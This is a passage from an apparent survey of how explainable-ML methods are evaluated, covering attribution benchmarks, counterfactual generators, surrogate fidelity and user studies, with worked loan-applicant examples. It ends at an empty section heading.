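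Correlation can also change which method performs best. Selbæk and Hammer tested whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the model's predictions. One method they tested was the partial dependence plot (PDP), a curve that shows the model's average prediction when a feature, such as income, is set to a given value for everyone. To rebuild the prediction for a new applicant, they read each feature's effect off its curve and added the effects. For SHAP and LIME, they first made curves by averaging the attributions of people with similar values of the feature. They scored the result by R², which is 1 for a perfect match with the model and 0 for always guessing the average.

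On 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.798, PDP 0.702 and LIME 0.540. On five artificial datasets with independent features, PDP beat SHAP on all five, but only by 0.005 on average. This is expected from Selbæk and Hammer's proof that PDP curves give the best possible sum of single-feature effects when features are independent.

The model f = x₁ × x₂ shows how correlation helps SHAP on this test when both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The PDP curve for x₁ multiplies each value by the mean of x₂, which is 0, so it is flat and useless for prediction. SHAP gives each feature half of the product's deviation from its mean. If the features are independent, averaging x₁'s attributions over everyone with the same x₁ also gives a flat curve. If their correlation is 0.9, people with a large x₁ usually have a similar x₂, so the SHAP curve rises with x₁². Adding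 SHAP's curves for the two features gives an R² of 0.98, while PDP still scores 0.

This advantage is useful for predicting how the model treats typical people. But the curve would mislead someone who could change x₁ alone, because it also includes the usual change in x₂. The real and artificial data differ in more than correlation, so comparing them can't show how much of SHAP's lead comes from correlation. LIME's low score is partly due to scale. When the researchers allowed each curve to be stretched or shrunk to fit, LIME's score rose to 0.762, SHAP's to 0.823 and PDP's to 0.805.

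Correlated features hurt PDP more for some types of model than for others. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.85, PDP scored 0.905 for random forests and 0.885 for boosted trees, but 0.623 for a support vector machine and 0.541 for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from how models handle unusual inputs. PDP runs the model on combinations of values that rarely occur, such as a very high income with a very low tax bill. A tree ensemble can only return values it learned from real cases, while a neural network may extrapolate to extreme values.

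Faber's objection that an answer key may not match the trained model also applies here. Ayad and colleagues generated 24 datasets with two features, including some where only the first feature determines the label. If the second feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, their key assigns the second an importance of 0.9. But in their results, the decision tree trained on this data without label noise used only the first feature, so a faithful explanation would assign the second an importance of zero. Their warning that LIME overrates irrelevant features is more convincing where the features are uncorrelated.

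### Model class and type of task

BEExAI can't show whether the type of model changes the ranking of explanation methods, because half of its methods ran only on neural networks. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) ran each of its methods on both random forests and support vector machines and found the same ranking for both models, with SHAP ahead of LIME and LIME ahead of DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals.

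The type of task changes how an explanation should be scored. In classification, the important features are usually those that raise the probability of the predicted class. In regression, a feature that lowers a predicted house price by £50,000 matters as much as one that raises it by £50,000. Sithakoul and colleagues therefore ranked features by absolute attribution for regression and kept the signs for classification. When they kept the signs for regression, features with large negative attributions ended up at the bottom of the ranking, and removing them caused a second large change in the prediction. After this adjustment, Shapley value sampling ranked first in the masking tests for both types of task, so there is no sign that the type of task changes which method performs best.

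### Position and word biases in text

Explanations of text models can favour certain words or positions even when these carry no information about the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One set mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third arranged different punctuation marks in random order. They trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT on every set and recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked highest.

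Over many sequences, an unbiased explanation method should choose every position equally often. The table shows how far the choices were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the six methods.

| Sequences | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Word bias, BERT | Word bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
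| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

BERT had more position bias than ModernBERT in 13 of 18 combinations of method and dataset, while ModernBERT had more word bias in 15 of 18. These differences held for most methods, so they probably reflect the models. The explanation method also affects bias. On BERT, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.39 to 0.53, compared with 0.11 to 0.37 for the other five methods on the same networks. In one example, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token.

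Copies of the same model trained with different random seeds also gave explanations that favoured different positions. A network trained on random labels may itself respond more to some positions than others. A faithful explanation would then look biased, so the method furthest from an even spread would not necessarily be the worst.

Kamp and colleagues then trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect, and the models did so almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, which the researchers tested in all six orders. Explanations of BERT still slightly favoured the last sentence, but the gradient was no longer the outlier. For texts with causal statements, Integrated Gradients had the most position bias on BERT, and a version of SHAP had the most on ModernBERT. A method's position bias on one text task is therefore a poor predictor of its bias on another.

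### Language models, graphs and sequences

Large language models add a complication because each new word depends on both the prompt and the words the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method called CAGE, which traces influence from the prompt through these intermediate words. The researchers added CAGE to five existing attribution methods and ran removal tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B with two sets of questions. CAGE improved the score in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. This is strong evidence for including the intermediate words, at least when methods are judged by removal tests, but it does not show which of the five methods is best.

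Attribution methods are hard to compare because their scores have different distributions. Some tests use the scores to decide how much of each word to keep, so a method with higher scores overall leaves more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount.

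For graph neural networks, *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) compared explanation methods on three common architectures. GNNExplainer, which searches for the part of a graph that preserves the prediction, had the highest fidelity on all three. But its explanations were much larger, and keeping more of the graph makes it easier to preserve the prediction. The paper's own method selected about one node, and its fidelity fell to 73.7 per cent on one architecture. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained ten networks, because networks trained from different seeds can vary substantially. It points out that earlier studies trained a single network and repeated only the explanations.

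*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on business-process logs, which record events such as the steps in handling an insurance claim, and found that it was less stable on datasets with longer sequences. The correlation between its stability and average sequence length was −0.66 for neural networks but only −0.16 for XGBoost. For ordinary time series, length can rule a method out. According to *TimeSliver* (2026), LIMESegment, a version of LIME for time series, works only on single-channel series of fewer than 500 steps, and one of that paper's sleep recordings has 3,000.

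### Which effects are repeatable

The number of features has the most consistent effect. Kim, the study of process logs, and Alkhonini and Fkih all found that LIME usually becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. The way LIME samples inputs is one reason to expect this, and the same reasoning applies to KernelSHAP but not to TreeSHAP. Correlation between features puts PDP at a disadvantage to SHAP when the aim is to reproduce a model's typical predictions. However, Alkhonini and Fkih found that MAPLE, which fits local linear models using neighbourhoods learned by trees, did better than Shapley-based methods when correlation was high.

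Sample size has hardly been tested on its own. Kim's largest dataset also had the most encoded columns. The artificial datasets of Selbæk and Hammer all had 2,000 rows, and those of Ayad and colleagues all had 1,000. A better test would be to draw samples of different sizes from one dataset, train a model on each and compare the rankings.

The main tabular comparisons also leave out tabular foundation models, a newer type of model that makes predictions for a new table by using its labelled rows as context, without training on that table. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, note that these models predict well but that their many attention layers make it hard to work out what each feature contributed. If a bank used one to score an applicant, the score would depend on the past applicants in the context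 as well as on the new applicant, but an ordinary feature attribution would cover only the new applicant's features.

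## Comparing counterfactual generators and surrogate models on their own terms

Most of the comparisons so far rank feature attributions against one another, using tests that need a number for every feature. In a removal test, for instance, these numbers determine which feature to delete first. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input instead, and a surrogate model gives a formula or a set of rules, so researchers use other measures to compare them.

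### What a counterfactual search tries to do

A program that produces counterfactual explanations is called a generator. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, describe its usual task as finding the cheapest allowed change that gets the person the result they want:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) > θ and x′ − x in A

Here c is the cost of moving from the original input x to the new input x′, θ is the score needed for approval, and A is the set of allowed changes, which might exclude becoming younger. Many generators replace the strict condition on the score with a penalty for missing a target t:

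minimise (f(x′) − t)² + λ × c(x, x′)

The penalty version can stop just short of the target. Suppose the refused applicant with 70 points can change only income, and t = 100. If the size of the change is measured as the rise in income in thousands of pounds and λ = 4, the best compromise is a rise of £14,500, which brings the score to 99 points, so the applicant is refused again. In this example the search always stops λ/4 points short, so the software has to repeat it with a smaller λ or aim above the threshold. A search that follows gradients can also get stuck. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that, for this reason, the method of Wachter and colleagues reached the target class in only 84.6 per cent of cases, while every other generator always reached it.

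Reaching the target cheaply is only part of what people want from a counterfactual. The table gives the properties that most benchmarks measure.

| Property | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Validity | Share of counterfactuals that get the target prediction |
| Proximity | Distance from x, often with each change divided by the feature's typical spread |
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Plausibility | How closely x′ resembles real data, for example its estimated density |
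| Actionability | Number of changes to features that the person cannot change |
| Diversity | Average distance between several counterfactuals offered for the same input |
| Robustness to retraining | Share of later versions of the model that still give the target prediction |

### One applicant, two counterfactuals

The refused applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has been in the job for two years. Counterfactual A raises income to £45,000. Counterfactual B raises income to £36,000 and cuts debt to £4,000. Both score exactly 100, so both are valid.

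| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 1 | 2 | A |
| Total change in thousands of pounds | 15 | 12 | B |
| Total change in spreads (£10,000 for income, £5,000 for debt) | 1.5 | 1.8 | A |
| Score after a retraining that weighs debt more | 99 | 100.2 | B |
| Score after a retraining that weighs income more | 100.5 | 99.6 | A |

In the first retraining, the model subtracts 3.2 points per £1,000 of debt instead of 3, and its constant rises from 32 to 33. In the second, it adds 2.1 points per £1,000 of income instead of 2, and the constant falls to 28. Each retraining invalidates one of the counterfactuals because both lie exactly on the threshold, where a search for the smallest change normally ends. A safety margin of five points would require the applicant to earn another £2,500.

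The other properties depend on facts outside the formula. If most approved applicants owe little, B is more plausible. If the debt is a student loan on a fixed schedule, only A is actionable. A bank could also show both to give the applicant more diverse options.

One way to avoid choosing between measures is to keep every counterfactual that is not worse than another on all of them. This rule keeps both A and B. The R package described in *counterfactuals* (2023) counts such options and computes their hypervolume, which combines several measures into one number. With two measures, the hypervolume of a single counterfactual is the area between it and a chosen worst case, and that choice can change which counterfactual scores higher. If the worst case is three changed features and a total change of £20,000, then, counting money in thousands of pounds, A scores 2 × 5 = 10 and B scores 1 × 8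 = 8. If the total change in the worst case is £16,000 instead, A scores 2 × 1 = 2 and B scores 1 × 4 = 4.

### Two general benchmarks

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested 11 generators on data about income, reoffending and credit, with a neural network and a logistic regression for each dataset. The table shows results for eight of the generators on the neural network for the income data. "Supported" measures plausibility as the average share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual. A change is unnecessary if undoing it would leave the decision the same.

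| Generator | How it searches | Success | Supported | Unnecessary changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | Solves the problem exactly for a LIME surrogate | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 1.59 |
| CEM | Gradients, with two distance penalties | 1.00 | 0.26 | 3.96 | 1.10 |
| DiCE | Gradients, seeking a varied set | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | Random samples at increasing distances | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.77 | 0.01 |
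| Wachter | Gradients, with one distance penalty | 0.50 | 0.23 | 4.45 | 15.72 |
| CLUE | Gradients inside a generative model, avoiding uncertain predictions | 1.00 | 0.82 | 8.05 | 2.70 |
| FACE | Paths through dense data to a real case | 0.99 | 0.65 | 5.19 | 4.36 |
| REVISE | Gradients inside a generative model | 1.00 | 0.20 | 8.65 | 8.33 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that no generator beat all its competitors. DiCE looks like a good all-round choice in this table, but among the generators that treat features as independent, DiCE and AR-LIME changed the fewest features while CEM had the lowest total change. This is the same conflict as between A and B.

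The order also changed with the model. CLUE had higher support than REVISE on the neural network (0.82 against 0.20), but lower support on the logistic regression for the same data (0.33 against 0.62). On the credit data, both scored 1.00 with the neural network. High scores are easier to get there because 93 per cent of people have the favourable label, compared with 24 per cent in the income data, so a counterfactual is much more likely to land among favourable cases.

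The largest of the recent benchmarks is by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, who compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. They found that each did well on some measures at the expense of others:

- CADEX, a gradient method borrowed from research on fooling classifiers, produced the closest counterfactuals, but often in regions with little data.
- DiCE changed the fewest features.
- PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both use generative models, almost always reached the target and gave plausible results.
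- SACE, which adapts past cases, gave the most distant counterfactuals.

Average running times ranged from 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE to 474.4 seconds for CEGP. Some of the 14 methods search for one piece of advice that works for a whole population, which is much harder. The advice from one of these, AReS, was valid for only 17 per cent of cases in the Adult income data.

PPCEF's plausibility score needs some caution because PPCEF guides its search with a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how common an input is, and Furman and colleagues also use a normalizing flow to measure plausibility. Two of them also helped develop PPCEF. CCHVAE uses a different kind of generative model and also scored well, so the shared use of normalizing flows can't fully explain PPCEF's score. The published averages combine results for logistic regressions and neural networks, which hides any reversal like the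 one between CLUE and REVISE.

For regression, the methods in the benchmark had to raise the prediction by 20 per cent of the output's range. Furman and colleagues name the method of Wachter and colleagues as the clear winner over its one competitor. It was faster and its counterfactuals were more plausible, but neither method was good at reaching the target. Both missed it by about 0.1 on average, which is half the required increase for outputs scaled from 0 to 1.

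Proximity and plausibility conflict because the closest valid input is usually on the decision boundary, and typical approved applicants are usually some way beyond it. A generator designed to produce typical cases therefore has to change the input more.

### Counterfactuals after the model changes

Suppose the applicant spends a year raising their income to £45,000 but is still refused because the bank has retrained its model. Several generators try to produce counterfactuals that remain valid after the model changes, but their inventors tested them against different kinds of change. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran the same test on eight generators, using four datasets. They trained five neural networks on each dataset, generated counterfactuals for each network, and checked them against 200 altered versions of that network. They used eight kinds of alteration,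 including resampled training data, flipped labels, a new random start, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights.

The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a counterfactual valid both for the original network and after the change, averaged over all changes. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in typical spreads. RobX appears twice because the researchers ran it with two settings.

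| Generator | Still valid, HELOC | Distance, HELOC | Still valid, Breast Cancer | Distance, Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 93.8 | 0.363 | 53.1 | 0.689 |
| Wachter | 52.0 | 0.435 | 67.8 | 1.157 |
| ROAR-LIME | 86.2 | 0.477 | 94.6 | 1.232 |
| RBR | 65.2 | 0.487 | 77.1 | 1.097 |
| Nearest real case | 83.1 | 0.858 | 94.8 | 1.554 |
| BetaRCE | 97.7 | 0.920 | 97.0 | 1.860 |
| RNCE | 99.2 | 0.948 | 98.5 | 1.571 |
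| RobX, balanced | 100.0 | 0.959 | 99.9 | 1.917 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0 | 1.367 | 100.0 | 2.616 |

The most robust generators make the largest changes, but greater robustness does not always require a larger change. On HELOC, APΔS produced counterfactuals that were both closer to the original input and far more robust than Wachter's, and the same was true on two other datasets. RobX's strict setting made changes 43 per cent larger than its balanced setting did on HELOC, with no measurable gain in robustness.

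APΔS provides a probabilistic guarantee that its counterfactuals will withstand small changes to a network's weights. On Breast Cancer, 94 per cent of them remained valid after such changes, but only 11 per cent did after retraining from a new random start. The small weight changes altered 0.95 per cent of the networks' predictions, compared with 4.57 per cent for a new start, so the guarantee covers the mildest kind of change in the benchmark. APΔS uses trial updates of the network to estimate how large a weight change its counterfactuals should be designed to withstand. This estimate was about six times as large on HELOC as on Breast Cancer, which may explain why APΔS did so much better on HELOC.

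A robustness score can hide failures if it counts only counterfactuals that were valid for the original network. On a wine-quality dataset, ROAR-LIME scored 93.1 per cent on this measure, close to RNCE's 98.9. But only 72.8 per cent of ROAR-LIME's counterfactuals were valid to begin with, so only 67.8 per cent of requests produced one that was both valid and robust. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore report both figures.

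Protecting a counterfactual against one problem can make it worse in another way. ARMIN, a generator for applications with missing entries, requires each counterfactual to be valid under several guesses at the missing values. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, its counterfactuals were usually valid for the complete application but were the least plausible of all the methods tested.

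### Counterfactual images

For images, the order of the generators can change with the dataset. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested five generators on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), using nine networks. They asked for every possible change of class, such as turning a 7 into each of the other nine digits. On the digits, alibi-CF made by far the smallest changes, with an average distance of 5.4, compared with 15.5 to 15.8 for three generators that use a generative network. On the photographs, its average distance was 32.1, about twice theirs.

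Success rates varied just as much. PIECE, one of the three, produced the requested class for 27 per cent of the digit requests and 75 per cent of the photograph requests. Many digit benchmarks would miss this because they test only one target class per image. The generators use two different software libraries, so Kareem and colleagues had to train separate versions of most networks. The accuracy of these versions differed by up to 5.3 percentage points, which may account for some of the differences between generators.

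The measures of plausibility disagreed as well. Two common ones use autoencoders, networks trained to compress and rebuild images of a given kind. An image that such a network rebuilds badly is probably unlike its training data. On the digits, the generator alibi-Proto-CF was the best of the five on one of these measures and the worst on the other. It was also the worst on Moran's I, which measures how similar neighbouring pixels are. A low value can indicate a speckled or checkerboard pattern that no handwritten digit would have.

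### How the model limits the choice of generator

Many counterfactual generators work only with certain types of model, which narrows the choice before any comparison. Of the 11 that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, six need gradients and one needs a linear model, so a bank that uses an ensemble of decision trees can choose from only four. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this restriction matters most for tabular data, where random forests and XGBoost are still popular.

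Tree ensembles also have an advantage, because specialised methods can find the closest counterfactual with certainty. An ensemble divides the input space into boxes and gives the same prediction everywhere in a box, so the problem is to find the nearest box with the desired prediction. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) compares a new exact method for random forests with four others, including OCEAN, which is also exact, and LIRE and DiCE, which do not guarantee the closest counterfactual. The exact methods always tie on validity and distance, so only running time and similar practical matters can separate them. Users can therefore rely on a conditional ranking in which, if the model is a random forest and the bank has chosen a distance measure, no generator can find a closer counterfactual than an exact method.

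An exact method also guarantees that no closer input gets a different decision, which Günther and colleagues require of an informative counterfactual. It doesn't make the counterfactual plausible. LIRE, one of the inexact methods in the comparison, searches only the regions that contain training data, which makes its counterfactuals more realistic but loses the guarantee.

The three tabular benchmarks with the most detailed results offer little help to users of tree ensembles. Pawelczyk and colleagues used neural networks and logistic regressions, as did Furman and colleagues, while Kostrzewa and Zięba used only neural networks because two of their generators require them. Versions of the same generator may also differ in whether they work with trees. The version of DiCE in the 2021 benchmark uses gradients, while the version in *Counterfactual Maps* uses random sampling and works on forests.

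### Fidelity of surrogate models

The main measure for a surrogate g is fidelity, which is how closely it imitates the original model f. For decisions, fidelity is usually the share of inputs on which the two agree. For scores, it is usually R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the model's average score. A surrogate that always predicts the average gets an R² of 0, but agreement has no such built-in reference point. If a model approves 95 per cent of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with it 95 per cent of the time and explains nothing.

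Even an informative surrogate that closely agrees with the model can give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with less than a year in the job and anyone whose debt is more than a quarter of their income. A global surrogate tree with a single split refuses anyone who owes more than £9,000, and it agrees with the model on 950 of 1,000 past applicants. A new applicant earns £60,000, owes £10,000 and started the job six months ago. Both the model and the tree refuse, so the case counts as agreement. But the debt is only a sixth of the applicant's income, below the model's limit, and the model refused because of the short time in the job. Repaying £2,000 would change the tree's decision but not the model's.

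R² can hide an error of this kind for every applicant, as the bank's income cap shows. If incomes are spread evenly between zero and £100,000, the straight line that best fits the income part of the score is again 25 + income (in thousands of pounds). This line assigns 1 point to each £1,000, but the true figure is 2 points below the cap and 0 above it. The next table compares this global line with the local line 2 × income, which is exact near the refused applicant.

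| Surrogate | R² for incomes of £20,000 to £40,000 | R² for incomes of £0 to £100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Local line, 2 × income | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Global line, 25 + income | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Each line has higher fidelity on the range it was fitted to. A negative R² means the local line does worse over the whole range than always predicting the average. Anyone comparing local and global surrogates therefore needs to state which inputs the comparison covers. A fair choice between them depends on whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model.

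### Fidelity against size and stability

A larger surrogate can match the model more closely but is harder to read. A tree gives one fixed value to each range of incomes. For the same income curve, the best possible tree has an R² of 0.84 with 2 ranges, 0.97 with 4 and 0.99 with 8. Most of the improvement comes from the first few ranges, so a tree with 4 might be a sensible compromise.

But size means different things for different surrogates. A surrogate with two straight pieces, one on each side of the cap, would match the curve perfectly and still be easy to read. The trees also have a weakness that R² doesn't show. The best tree with two ranges splits at about £31,700, so it predicts that a £1,000 raise would change nothing for the applicant on £30,000, although the model would add 2 points. At the split, the tree's prediction jumps by more than 60 points, but the model has no such jump.

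If a surrogate is both simple and accurate enough, the bank could use it in place of the original model. The bank would then no longer need to check whether the surrogate's explanation matches another model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes MAPLE, which fits local linear models, as suitable both for explaining another model and for replacing it.

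Surrogates can also change when refitted. LIME's coefficients vary between runs because it draws new altered copies each time. A tree can change more abruptly because its first split uses a single feature and every later split depends on it. Suppose a split on debt would match the model's decisions for 95.0 per cent of all applicants and a split on monthly repayments for 94.8 per cent, and the two splits classify 6 per cent of applicants differently. In a random sample of 1,000 applicants, the gap between the two match rates has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. That is four times the true gap of 0.2, so the worse split would be chosen about 40 per cent of the time. Two analysts could then publish trees that give different main reasons for refusals, each with a fidelity of about 95 per cent.

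### Why the scores share no common scale

The refused applicant could receive an attribution of −20 points for income, advice to earn £45,000, or a surrogate with an R² of 0.80. Each kind of explanation is usually scored using something the others lack. Completeness is whether a list of numbers adds up to a gap in the prediction, and a counterfactual has no such list. Validity can only be measured for a proposed input, which an attribution does not provide. R² is calculated from predictions for many inputs, but a single counterfactual gives the model's decision for only one new input.

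Converting the scores to ranks doesn't solve the problem. If SHAP ranks first among attribution methods and RobX ranks first among counterfactual generators, we still don't know how SHAP compares with RobX. Averaging such ranks would only measure how each method compares with others of its own kind.

Counterfactuals have no common scale even for comparison with each other. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that there are no clear guidelines for using a single measure beyond checking validity, whereas fidelity can serve as that measure for some other explanations. The paper suggests that people could weigh the conflicting criteria themselves or decide that only one matters. A bank could assign a weight to each extra changed feature and each £1,000 change in income, but those weights would come from the bank or the applicant, not from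 the model.

### Converting one kind of explanation into another

If researchers could turn every explanation into the same form, they could score them all with one measure. The most direct evidence on this comes from generators that turn a surrogate into a counterfactual. AR-LIME fits LIME's linear surrogate near the applicant, finds the smallest change that switches the surrogate's prediction to approval, and presents that change as advice about the real model. For neural networks, this advice worked in 28 per cent of cases on the income data and 7 per cent on the credit data.

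The surrogate causes only some of these failures. AR is the same search without LIME. On logistic regressions, using the exact coefficients, it succeeded in only 52 and 39 per cent of cases. ROAR-LIME also uses a LIME surrogate, but between 72.8 and 99.7 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid for the real network, depending on the dataset. ROAR-LIME allows for errors in the surrogate's coefficients, and Kostrzewa and Zięba tuned it to reach the target as often as possible. This kind of test therefore measures the search and the surrogate together.

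Advice based on an accurate local surrogate can still be bad if it requires a larger change than the surrogate covers. An applicant who earns £45,000, owes £15,000 and has two years in the job scores 85, which is 15 points too low. The local surrogate adds 2 points per £1,000 of income, which implies that an income of £52,500 would be enough. But the income cap limits the gain to 10 points, so the bank would refuse the applicant again.

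Turning an attribution into a counterfactual requires an extra rule for how far to move each feature. One possible rule sets features to their baseline values one at a time, starting with the one that lowered the score most, until the decision changes. The first refused applicant had attributions of −20 for income, −12 for time in the job and −6 for debt. Raising income to the typical £40,000 gives 90 points, and then increasing time in the job to the typical five years gives 102. The resulting advice is to earn £10,000 more and wait three years. The rule could not find counterfactual A, which involves no waiting, because the rule never moves a feature past its baseline.

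Software can also measure feature importance by counting how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals. Four counterfactuals for this applicant are earning £45,000, clearing the debt, combining a smaller raise with a partial repayment, and staying in the job another seven and a half years. Income and debt each change twice, and time in the job changes once. The attribution, however, gives time in the job twice as much weight as debt. Neither ranking is wrong, because the applicant's debt is close to the typical £8,000 and so explains little of the gap to a typical applicant, but repaying it is still an effective way to gain points. *NICE* (2021), which presents a generator based on the nearest real cases, mentions earlier work that combined feature importance with counterfactuals because the two may highlight different features.

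One can also compare explanations by converting each into a surrogate model. Selbæk and Hammer did this for attributions by turning SHAP and LIME values into curves and measuring how well the curves reproduced the model's predictions. For counterfactuals, a score called discriminative power is computed by training a new classifier on only the original input and its counterfactuals. The classifier gives every other input the decision of the nearest example, and the score is its accuracy on real cases near the original.

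This conversion can penalise a counterfactual for being close to the applicant. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and counterfactual A earns £45,000, so the new classifier switches from refusal to approval halfway between them, at £37,500. It would approve an otherwise identical person on £40,000, whom the bank's model refuses with 90 points. A counterfactual with an income of £60,000 would move the switch to £45,000, matching the bank's model. It would therefore score better than A, although the applicant needs a raise of only £15,000, not £30,000.

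## Comparing methods by what people can do with them

Attributions, counterfactuals and surrogates share no technical score, but researchers can measure how well people do a task with each of them. Suppose three groups of loan officers each get a different explanation of the refusal at 70 points: the list of attributions, the advice to earn £45,000, or the local formula. All three groups then predict whether the bank would lend to this applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £5,000. The correct answer is yes, because the applicant would score 105 points. Researchers can then compare the three kinds of explanation by the share of correct answers in each group.

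The result depends on the question the officers are asked. Here they can work out the answer from the local formula with simple arithmetic, while the advice about £45,000 doesn't cover the case. If they had to say what income would be enough with nothing else changed, the advice would give the answer directly.

### Four kinds of test

| Design | What the person has to do | What counts as success |
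|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output for an input | Matching the model, even where the model is wrong |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predict the model's output after a change to an input whose original output they know | Matching the model |
| Fault finding | Work out whether the model has a fault that the researchers planted | Finding the fault |
| Supported decision | Make a real decision, such as whether a payment is fraudulent | Correct decisions, time taken, money saved |

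Simulation tests are easy to design badly. LIME's output includes an estimate of the prediction, so anyone who sees it beside the test input can simply copy the answer. People can also do well by guessing the true label, because an accurate model usually predicts it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent both. In forward simulation, they explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

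A decision study needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation, so that the benefit of the explanation can be separated from the benefit of the prediction. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier test of SHAP for lacking this group in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The test, which involved five anaesthetists, compared the complete system only with the doctors' unaided judgement.

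### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal compared five methods from several families. LIME fits a local linear surrogate, Anchor gives a rule, and Decision Boundary shows the steps from the input to a counterfactual. Prototype shows the most similar case that a specially built model has learned, and Composite combines the other four. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for people's incomes, first without explanations and then with them.

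The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
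| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on tabular data and Prototype in counterfactual simulation produced a statistically significant gain. With 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, about one would appear significant by chance even if no method helped, so these two results are tentative. The results are also too imprecise to rank the methods. On tabular data, for example, LIME leads Decision Boundary by 6 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points.

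### Six heatmap methods in three settings

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 online workers to test image attributions. After screening, each of three settings had about 240 people, or 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and one method's heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps.

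In the first setting, a network used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, a network classified leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. A score of 1.34 in the table means that people who saw heatmaps were right 34 per cent more often than people who saw the same predictions without them.

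| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The gradient tied for last among the real methods on huskies and for first on leaves. But five of the methods were within 0.03 of one another on leaves, so their order there means little. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant gains on huskies, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant gains on leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

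Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know which visual feature the network used, not just where it is in the image. People can easily recognize snow behind a husky once a heatmap highlights it, but a highlighted ear doesn't show them which detail of the ear separates two kinds of fox. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Users could check how alike these regions look before choosing a method, although three pairs of classes are too few to establish the pattern.

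### LIME for one question, SHAP for another

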